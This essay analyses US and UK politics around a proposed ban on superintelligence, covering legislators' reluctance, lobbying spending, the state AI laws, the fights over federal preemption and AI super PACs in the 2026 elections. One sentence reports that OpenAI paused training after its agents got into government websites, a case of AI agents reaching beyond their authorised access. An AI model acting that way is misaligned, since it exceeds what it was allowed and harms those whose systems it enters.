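Some legislators openly disbelieve the warnings. Three Republican senators, Ted Cruz, Rick Scott and Ted Budd, suggested to Raw Story for *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) that AI companies had commercial motives for raising the alarm. Scott added that people with families "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family". Budd wanted engineers to focus on safety, but saw no need to slow down because China wasn't slowing down. Cruz's "scary as hell" remark that same month, though, suggests that he did not mind sounding alarmed.

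The best evidence for disbelief comes from an anonymous Democrat, the most senior on a House or Senate committee, who told Solender that Coxon was wrong. If fear of seeming alarmist were hiding a great deal of private concern, politicians should express that concern when promised anonymity, but this one expressed doubt. By that week, a Democrat may have found it more awkward to dismiss the danger than to proclaim it.

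The same member said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". A colleague who knows or suspects that the member thinks this has a good reason to keep quiet about extinction. Disbelief and fear can therefore both explain how Congress as a whole behaves, because speaking becomes riskier for everyone else as sceptics become more numerous and more senior.

Many politicians who stay silent about superintelligence have probably never thought about it, rather than being afraid or unconvinced. The anonymous Democrat supported a select committee partly because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn about AI when the committee could do it for them. In Britain, nearly half of those who had not already backed ControlAI's campaign signed after a meeting. A briefing can inform politicians, and a list of respectable names can make signing feel safer. But 45 minutes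 seems unlikely to overcome a strong fear of ridicule in so many people, so ignorance was probably the larger obstacle for most of them.

Fear of seeming alarmist explains why politicians stay silent about the danger better than it explains why so few sponsor a ban. By the end of September 2026, members of both parties had said on the record that AI might escape human control or destroy us. Speaker Mike Johnson had offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Members who had already used the word "Terminator" had little reason left to worry about seeming alarmist. If they still would not sponsor a ban, they had another reason, such as concern about China, doubts about the bill, or the prospect of an AI super PAC spending against them.

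## How does the technology industry lobby on AI limits?

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying the US government in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news arm of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The table shows what six companies spent in the previous quarter, using figures from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics.

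| Company | Federal lobbying, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The six companies paid 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress. That was up from 307 in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). Alphabet's increase, from 88 lobbyists to 111, was larger than the overall increase, while Meta stayed at 86.

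Figures for lobbying spending differ between sources. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Google spent $3.57 million in the second quarter, well below Issue One's figure for Alphabet. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million that quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million, so combining the two groups' numbers would not give a reliable trend.

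US law requires a company to list the bills and subjects it lobbied on, but not how it divided the money between them, which side it took or which officials it met. People who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying do not have to register. Lobbying reports also generally omit advertising, gifts to think tanks and election spending. Britain publishes even less. Its register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not companies' own staff, and it does not show how much money was spent.

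So Meta's $5.9 million doesn't measure its effort against AI limits. Issue One accused Meta of trying to add legal immunity to a bill on children's online safety, which has nothing to do with superintelligence. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025 while seeking permission to sell advanced chips to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the training company DeepLearning.AI. Trump relaxed the restrictions on those sales that July and lifted the ban in December. Counting only AI-related work, Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million in 2025, a record.

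Companies can also spend more on lobbying because they are in trouble. Anthropic's lobbying spending hit a quarterly record just as the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it, which took its models offline and forced it to negotiate, Axios reported. The sums are also small for companies of this size. The six companies in the table spent roughly $19 million on lobbying in three months, and the biggest cloud companies spend that much on AI projects about every 12 minutes. If lobbying simply bought votes, they would probably spend much more on it.

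### What lobbyists provide

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, proposes that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than trying to change legislators' minds. They do some of these legislators' work, such as research, drafting and counting likely votes. This help is valuable because legislators have little time. A member of the House may employ only 18 permanent staff to cover every subject and serve every constituent, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

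Suppose a legislator's technology adviser has 100 hours to spend on new bills, and a serious bill takes 80. She can finish only one, so choosing a superintelligence ban means giving up one other bill. Now suppose lobbyists do three quarters of the work on any bill they like. Those bills take her 20 hours each, so she can finish five, while the ban still takes 80. Choosing the ban now means giving up four other bills, even though nobody has argued with her about superintelligence.

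Campaigners can subsidise legislators too. ControlAI wrote Alex Sobel's bill for him, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with money from donors worried about AI, has placed fellows in congressional offices. Campaigners have far fewer people than the companies do, however. The theory explains well why so few members have a fully drafted ban, but is less useful for explaining why anyone would refuse to cosponsor one that Sanders and Casar have already written.

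Lobbyists also sell their connections to politicians. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a senator leaves office, lobbyists who once worked for that senator lose about 24% of their revenue. Their expertise doesn't change when the senator leaves, so clients must have been paying partly for access. The study measured revenue and did not establish that access changes laws.

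People from the industry have also entered government. David Sacks was a venture investor before he advised Trump on AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the venture investor Marc Andreessen got seats on a White House advisory council, according to Issue One. In Britain, Rishi Sunak moved from government to industry. He had founded the AI Safety Institute as prime minister, and in 2025 he took advisory jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic. Such moves make it easier for companies to be heard, but a president who wants faster AI development will also tend to appoint people who want it, so Trump might have held the same views without these advisers.

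In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper examined when business wins by studying the rules on hostile takeovers in four rich countries. This technical subject mattered greatly to managers and almost not at all to voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because politicians deferred to their expertise and the public paid little attention. Once a subject reached the front pages, that deference became politically risky and business lost much of its advantage.

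Superintelligence is an awkward case for this theory, because millions of people have heard the warnings but very few vote on them. A vote on a ban would get a lot of attention, but details such as which tests decide whether a system beats humans in "most domains" would get very little, and a company could make the ban ineffective by getting the details it wants. Culpepper's theory predicts that AI companies do well in negotiations over wording and badly in open votes, and there have now been enough fights over milder limits to test this.

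### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans for any AI model costing over $100 million to train, and to be able to shut it down. It would also have let the state sue developers over disasters their models caused. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and got most of them, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. It then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

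Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers, so this was probably not his main objection. SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its provisions on liability for disasters. The companies liked SB 53 much better. Matsui (2025), a letter by the California congresswoman Doris Matsui, recorded that Anthropic endorsed the law, OpenAI said it was "pleased" and Meta welcomed it.

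New York's RAISE Act became law in a weaker form. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry groups wanted Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill or align it with California's SB 53. She signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of the California law. The rewrite removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York still gave companies only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

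The clause removed in New York came closer than anything else in either state to prohibiting a dangerous system. If companies could get a governor to remove it, they could presumably greatly weaken the definitions in a federal ban.

### Three attempts at federal preemption

The companies' larger aim has been federal preemption, a national law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Sam Altman complained to the Senate in May 2025 about a "patchwork" of state laws, Fortune (2025) reported, and the industry wanted uniform, unintrusive rules. That month the House passed a tax and spending bill that would bar states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, as quoted in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. The bill set no federal standards in place of the state ones.

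Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* called the provision's inclusion in the bill "a stunning demonstration" of the industry's influence. The provision also drew very little attention. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the provision was in it and would have voted no if she had.

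Altman, Andreessen and the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey argued for the ten-year bar on state AI laws, according to TechCrunch's *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025). The Verge's *The war is on for Congress’ AI law ban* reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple mostly kept quiet in public, although Gonzalez and colleagues cited a Politico report that Google and Meta were urging Washington to rein in the states. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the bar, writing that without a federal plan it would be "the worst of both worlds", as quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

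By then, governors and state attorneys general of both parties had noticed the provision, as had child-safety groups. On 1 July 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters failed again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December Trump gave them part of what they wanted by executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws he thought too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept legislating. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors, and 13 more AI bills on the last day of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

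In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that offered concessions to defenders of state AI regulation in return for barring it. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter from advocacy groups about what is apparently the same draft, acknowledged that it would strengthen federal standards and require transparency from the largest developers. But the groups considered its bar on state regulation "the heart of this proposal" and the rest "wrapping". The proposal is still only a draft, but its terms would be very good for the companies, since the biggest ones already publish much of the required information under California's law.

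Culpepper's prediction holds up fairly well. The companies won in amendments, in a governor's office and deep in a thousand-page bill, but lost 99 to 1 when the Senate had to vote publicly. They have been much better at weakening rules than at preventing them. They might not be able to stop a ban on superintelligence if the public were paying attention, although a committed minority of senators can block most bills without industry's help.

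### What the companies have said about a ban

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia do not seem to have taken public positions on the Sanders-Casar bill. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that takes money from technology companies, criticized the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. ITIF (2026) said that "banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medicine and lower families' costs. That description fits the bill's temporary pause better than its permanent ban. The companies that fund ITIF do not necessarily agree with everything it publishes.

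The companies' leaders have said more about stopping superintelligence in general. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Lord Tarassenko expressed the same doubt about enforcement, but Altman and his colleagues had a company to protect. They preferred an international agency to inspect the most advanced projects.

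Amodei rejects a halt too, though he wants development to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave authoritarian states to build it. But he also wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". His follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is fairly close to the "skinny bill" that Casar suggested in November.

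Google's position is less clear. Demis Hassabis supports a pause only if everyone else joins, and no company can meet that condition by itself. Meta has an obvious reason to object to a law with "superintelligence" in its title, since Zuckerberg uses that word for the personal assistant he has planned.

Huang has been the most hostile to the warnings. He wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). Ruberry's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (2026) reports that he thinks fears of extinction are "not grounded on science". But he also said that laboratories that can't control their systems should shut down, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026). Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence could use the same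 principle to argue for a prohibition, but Huang evidently believes that competent companies can control one.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he compared the resulting deaths to murder.

Senator Sanders's office pointed out that Meta had promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. On 3 September the senator's office complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. Three weeks later OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, after it emerged that its agents had got into government websites. The pause was temporary, and OpenAI could reverse it at any time.

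### When chief executives ask for rules

If companies control Washington's AI policy, we would expect Washington to regulate when they ask it to. In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for the technology. He wanted the government to require companies to test their models for dangers, including loss of control, and to have the power to block unsafe ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 12 September he called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman replied the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in independent evaluators as well, in a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no such commitment.

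A week later, Trump answered that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. In the same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues reported. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors. Obedience to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI cannot explain his refusal of binding rules, because Anthropic's Amodei wanted such rules and the other two companies had publicly sided with calls for more oversight.

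The industry is divided, however. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a split between laboratories that want a coordinated slowdown and Nvidia, which sells them chips. Trump may have been listening to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whom he telephoned on stage that month, rather than Anthropic's Dario Amodei, even though Nvidia had spent less on lobbying than Anthropic in the second quarter. Huang also had an easier task, because he was telling Trump to do what Trump already wanted. Hall and Deardorff would expect lobbyists to do best with politicians who already agree with them.

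The chief executives asked for oversight in September, but none of them asked for a ban. Trump's resistance to rules they wanted is good evidence that he would resist a prohibition even if the whole industry stopped lobbying. It is much weaker evidence about members of Congress, some of whom might sponsor a ban if companies in their states supported it.

The leaders of the laboratories may also have wanted mild rules to avoid strict ones. A company gains by supporting a mild law if that law costs it less than the expected savings from making a strict law less likely. If the mild law costs $1 billion and the strict one $20 billion, the company gains once its support makes the strict law more than 5 percentage points less likely. A ban would cost these companies so much that even a slight chance of one could make large concessions worthwhile.

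In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, but in 2024 the company fought California's attempt to impose binding duties. It welcomed the milder state law that followed. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had not joined the call to slow down, signed the voluntary White House accord six days after Sanders and Casar published their bill. Companies give up little by making voluntary promises, and legislators who would rather not vote on a ban can point to those promises instead.

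Anthropic's record is harder to explain this way. Amodei was asking for binding regulation in June, before the news about OpenAI's agents and before any American bill to ban superintelligence, so there was hardly a ban to avert. His opposition to the ten-year bar in 2025 is stronger evidence. The bar would have removed every strict state law and required nothing of Anthropic in return, so a company that only wanted to escape strict rules should have supported it.

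Some critics think Anthropic has a different reason for supporting strict rules, which is that they hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told the New York Post (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, went further and called big business the father of AI regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is real, but noted that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow. If Amodei persuaded every company to slow down, Anthropic would keep its lead.

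This would account for Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year bar, but it does not easily explain why OpenAI agreed to slow down while it was behind. Companies may also want a law for a less cynical reason. Those that sincerely want to slow down together may face legal risk unless the government allows or orders it. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company that September, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. Amodei had already written that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

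Sincere or not, all these motives give the laboratories reason to oppose a permanent ban while supporting any limit that wouldn't force them to stop. Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. It would be hard to convince investors of such a market if the company could never build anything smarter than people.

The next lobbying reports, due on 20 January 2027, may show which companies lobbied on the Sanders-Casar bill, but not which side they took. A bill that banned only recursive self-improvement would better test what the companies want, because Amodei has already asked for a limit on the speed of such self-improvement. If Casar introduces one in the new Congress and the companies that called for pacing lobby against it, it will be much harder to believe that they wanted anything more than rules they found acceptable.

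## What have AI super PACs achieved?

AI executives and investors also spend money to influence who sits in Congress. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Most of the candidates they backed in close races lost. But a super PAC can also influence members it hasn't targeted, if they vote differently for fear that it will target them next.

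An American may give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election, and companies may not give anything. A super PAC may accept unlimited sums from both and spend them on ads for or against candidates, as long as it gives the candidates no money and doesn't coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of this spending to *Citizens United v. FEC*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Many politically active nonprofits don't have to, so critics call their spending "dark money". AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and such nonprofits by September 2026, according to the Center.

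The AI groups copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and investors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described Fairshake's method as collecting a huge fund, punishing candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and giving money to actual or potential friends in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and both lost. The next year Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted, and 102 House Democrats voted for it.

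Fairshake's influence on these events is less certain than its reputation suggests. Brown lost by under four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven, so he might have lost anyway. And 71 House Democrats voted for another crypto bill in May 2024, after Porter's defeat but months before Brown's.

### The two networks and Meta

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, planning to spend $100 million supporting AI-friendly politicians of both parties, Fortune (2025) reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives also gave heavily to Fairshake, according to Duong (2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard for AI. *What AI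 companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the spending as a way to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

In April the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But Tech Influence Watch, a project of the independent researcher Molly White, found $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings. The higher figure may include pledges and money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that runs issue campaigns and doesn't disclose its donors.

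Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one for other states. Future Caucus reported that both were meant to elect state candidates who support the American technology industry. State legislators cannot vote on a federal prohibition, but they write the laws that federal preemption would override.

The rival network, Public First, began a few months after Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. In February 2026, Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to opponents of regulation, WYSU (2026) reported. Sledge found that Anthropic had prohibited the use of its donation for elections. The donation may still increase election spending, because the nonprofit can use it for other work and spend more of its other donors'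 money on elections.

Leading the Future has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. Public First also has one for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. So "AI money" in a headline about a race may mean money for or against regulation, spent to support a candidate of either party. Neither network aims to prohibit superintelligence.

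### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, an open seat in Manhattan. Gizmodo reported that the group called his bill "ideological and politically motivated legislation".

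The two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026, and Sledge calculated that $21.3 million of it, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing Bores. According to Sataua, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Those figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's, but by either count the side that wanted AI regulation spent far more. Outside groups spent over $40 million on the race in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

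Some of the ads against Bores had little to do with AI safety and instead attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software the immigration agency ICE uses. Bores left Palantir in 2019 and said he did so because of the company's work for ICE. One of Leading the Future's backers was Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir.

The network also avoided AI in its ads elsewhere. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that the ad never explicitly mentioned AI, only investment in technology to "defeat China". In Illinois, AI and crypto groups told Democratic voters that their candidates would fight Trump, according to Fortune (2026). Voters who saw these ads were therefore not judging AI policy. This makes the threat harder for legislators to dismiss, because a popular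 position on AI doesn't protect them from an ad about immigration.

Bores lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but other factors could explain it. Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, backed Lasher, who had once worked for him. Roughly $17 million of the outside money came from groups other than the two AI networks. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so if AI money decided the race, he should have won. Attack ads may move voters more than supportive ones, but nobody has published evidence that separates the effect of the ads from other factors.

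It was also an odd victory for a group that wants light regulation, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote in an article on X, republished by Encode AI, that Leading the Future arguably should have backed Bores. In its election-night statement, Leading the Future did not name Bores and said it supported "strong and smart guardrails".

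The attack also brought in money for the other side. A week after the primary, Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Its organisers credited a backlash against pro-AI super PACs' attacks on candidates who favour regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

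Both networks had excellent records across the primaries as a whole, though a group can achieve such a record by choosing candidates who are going to win anyway. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office counted 25 wins and one loss among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two still awaiting their primaries. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores.

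### November

After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It had spent almost as much against Bores alone. Sledge found in late October that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how much voters had come to dislike AI.

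The one large exception, support for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, ended in defeat. Graham, a Republican who supported data centres, had taken over her late brother Lindsey's seat in July. Two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million to support her, and her opponents used the money against her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The narrator of one ad against Graham, quoted in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), said data centres were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that usually elects Republicans comfortably.

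The table shows how both networks did in South Carolina and six other closely watched races. The figures come from Sataua's analysis of Federal Election Commission data and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Network | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
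| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Singer lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
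| Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

A candidate's party predicted these results much better than the source of their AI money did. The Democrat won all six races in the table between a Democrat and a Republican, whichever network was helping. (Ricketts's opponent was an independent.) In Florida, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the Democrat won with less AI money. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own Republicans also did poorly.

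Big spenders with no particular interest in AI also lost that night. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. The Democratic sweep probably explains most of the AI groups' losses, though hostility to AI may have contributed to the sweep. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, Stan reported, and those measures had no party labels.

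The best-known figure about the election comes from White, who found that crypto and AI super PACs together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called and spent $74.7 million on the losing sides. Most of that money came from crypto super PACs rather than AI ones. The crypto super PAC Fairshake and its allies spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

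A spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, claimed success in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) counts wins in all 74 races where the network backed the favourite and in 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to losing sides. AI groups could claim a similarly high success rate by counting safe seats, but their supporters have been less positive about the results. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

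### Have they frightened legislators?

Super PACs can deter politicians even with a poor record in November's elections. White argued in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a single new member like Bores would have had little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send "a message to other candidates". If the message worked, politicians would have held back bills and speeches, which are hard to count because they never appeared.

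Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, enough for two campaigns the size of the one against Bores. To estimate roughly who has the most to fear, suppose it ran those campaigns against two House members chosen at random from the sponsors of a superintelligence ban, and that each campaign reduced the member's chance of re-election by 20 percentage points (an invented figure).

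| House sponsors of the ban | Each one's chance of being a target | Average cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 20 points |
| 10 | 20% | 4 points |
| 50 | 4% | 0.8 points |
| 107 | 2% | 0.4 points |

The last row uses the number of House Democrats who asked for votes on AI safeguards in September. A threat that barely matters to a group that large could still discourage the second or third sponsor of a ban, and as long as it does, the group of sponsors won't grow to that size. A real super PAC would target the most vulnerable members, which raises the risk for them and lowers it for everyone else. The two existing sponsors are fairly safe, since Sanders isn't due for re-election until 2030 and Casar represents a heavily Democratic part of Texas.

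Three kinds of evidence could show that the super PACs deter legislators: members who changed their votes after the groups appeared, sponsors who withdrew bills, and people in a position to know who admit that fear affected a decision. There is some evidence of the third kind. According to an article republished by The Greek Courier (2026), operatives in both parties acknowledged privately before the primaries that every campaign in a competitive primary had to take Leading the Future into account, alongside the crypto and pro-Israel groups. Their opinion carries some weight because they run campaigns, but taking a group into account is a much smaller step than abandoning a bill.

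There is less evidence that the super PACs have changed votes, partly because there have been few votes. The Senate's 99–1 vote against barring state AI laws took place nearly two months before Leading the Future started, and Congress has not held a comparable vote since. No member of Congress seems to have publicly withdrawn an AI bill because of the super PACs. The strongest possible example at state level is Governor Kathy Hochul's weakening of the RAISE Act in December 2025, four months after Leading the Future's launch. But companies were also lobbying her directly, so the super PAC may have made no difference.

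Other evidence suggests that many politicians weren't frightened. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that in June 2026, more than 200 state lawmakers of both parties from 42 states signed an open letter against federal preemption. They were opposing the main goal of Leading the Future, in a year when Meta was spending on state elections. The calculation above suggests that they could do so partly because no super PAC can punish 200 people. The letter is therefore good evidence that the groups failed to suppress a popular cause, but weaker evidence that they would fail to suppress one with only two sponsors.

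Retiring members provide a better test of whether fear of super PACs holds back support for prohibition. Dozens of House members, including progressive Democrats such as Nadler and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, had decided not to run again in 2026, so no super PAC could threaten their re-election. Yet none of them was named as a sponsor when the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act came out in September. Some may have wanted a job afterwards, or seen no point in joining a bill that would lapse in January. But if fear of super PACs had been holding back many supporters, at least a few retiring members should have signed on.

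Almost none of the money went toward supporting or opposing a superintelligence ban. Sanders and Casar announced their bill after most of the primaries, and Leading the Future had picked its targets because they supported much milder rules. The closest case was in Kansas, where Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an ad that praised AI and warned that politicians like Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit", White reported. AI groups spent only $81,000 in that race, and their candidate lost. Any effect on the ban has to be indirect. A member who saw $8.1 million spent over safety plans and incident reports might expect a ban to provoke at least as much spending.

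Such a member might also have fewer defenders than Bores did. Public First's donors supported him because they wanted the kind of law he had written. Anthropic opposes a halt to AI development. Public First could still help a member who backed one, but the member would be unwise to count on it.

### What is left of the threat

White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage depended on lawmakers' fear of them, and that the November elections greatly reduced that fear. The same reasoning applies to the AI groups, which lawmakers had less time to learn to fear. The AI groups' funding also looks less secure. At the start of October, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back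 down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from OpenAI's employees.

Some Republicans have concluded that opposing regulation is now politically riskier than supporting it. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026) that the party should turn the president's voluntary AI accord into law. Spicer doesn't hold office, and the accord is far from a prohibition. But his argument contradicts the belief that Fairshake's method relies on, which is that politicians who oppose the industry lose elections.

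The threat has weakened least in primaries, where turnout is low and voters can't choose by party. Crypto groups lost most of their competitive general-election races, but $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs went to winners. Their most expensive attack, $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois primary, still failed, and she is now on her way to the Senate.

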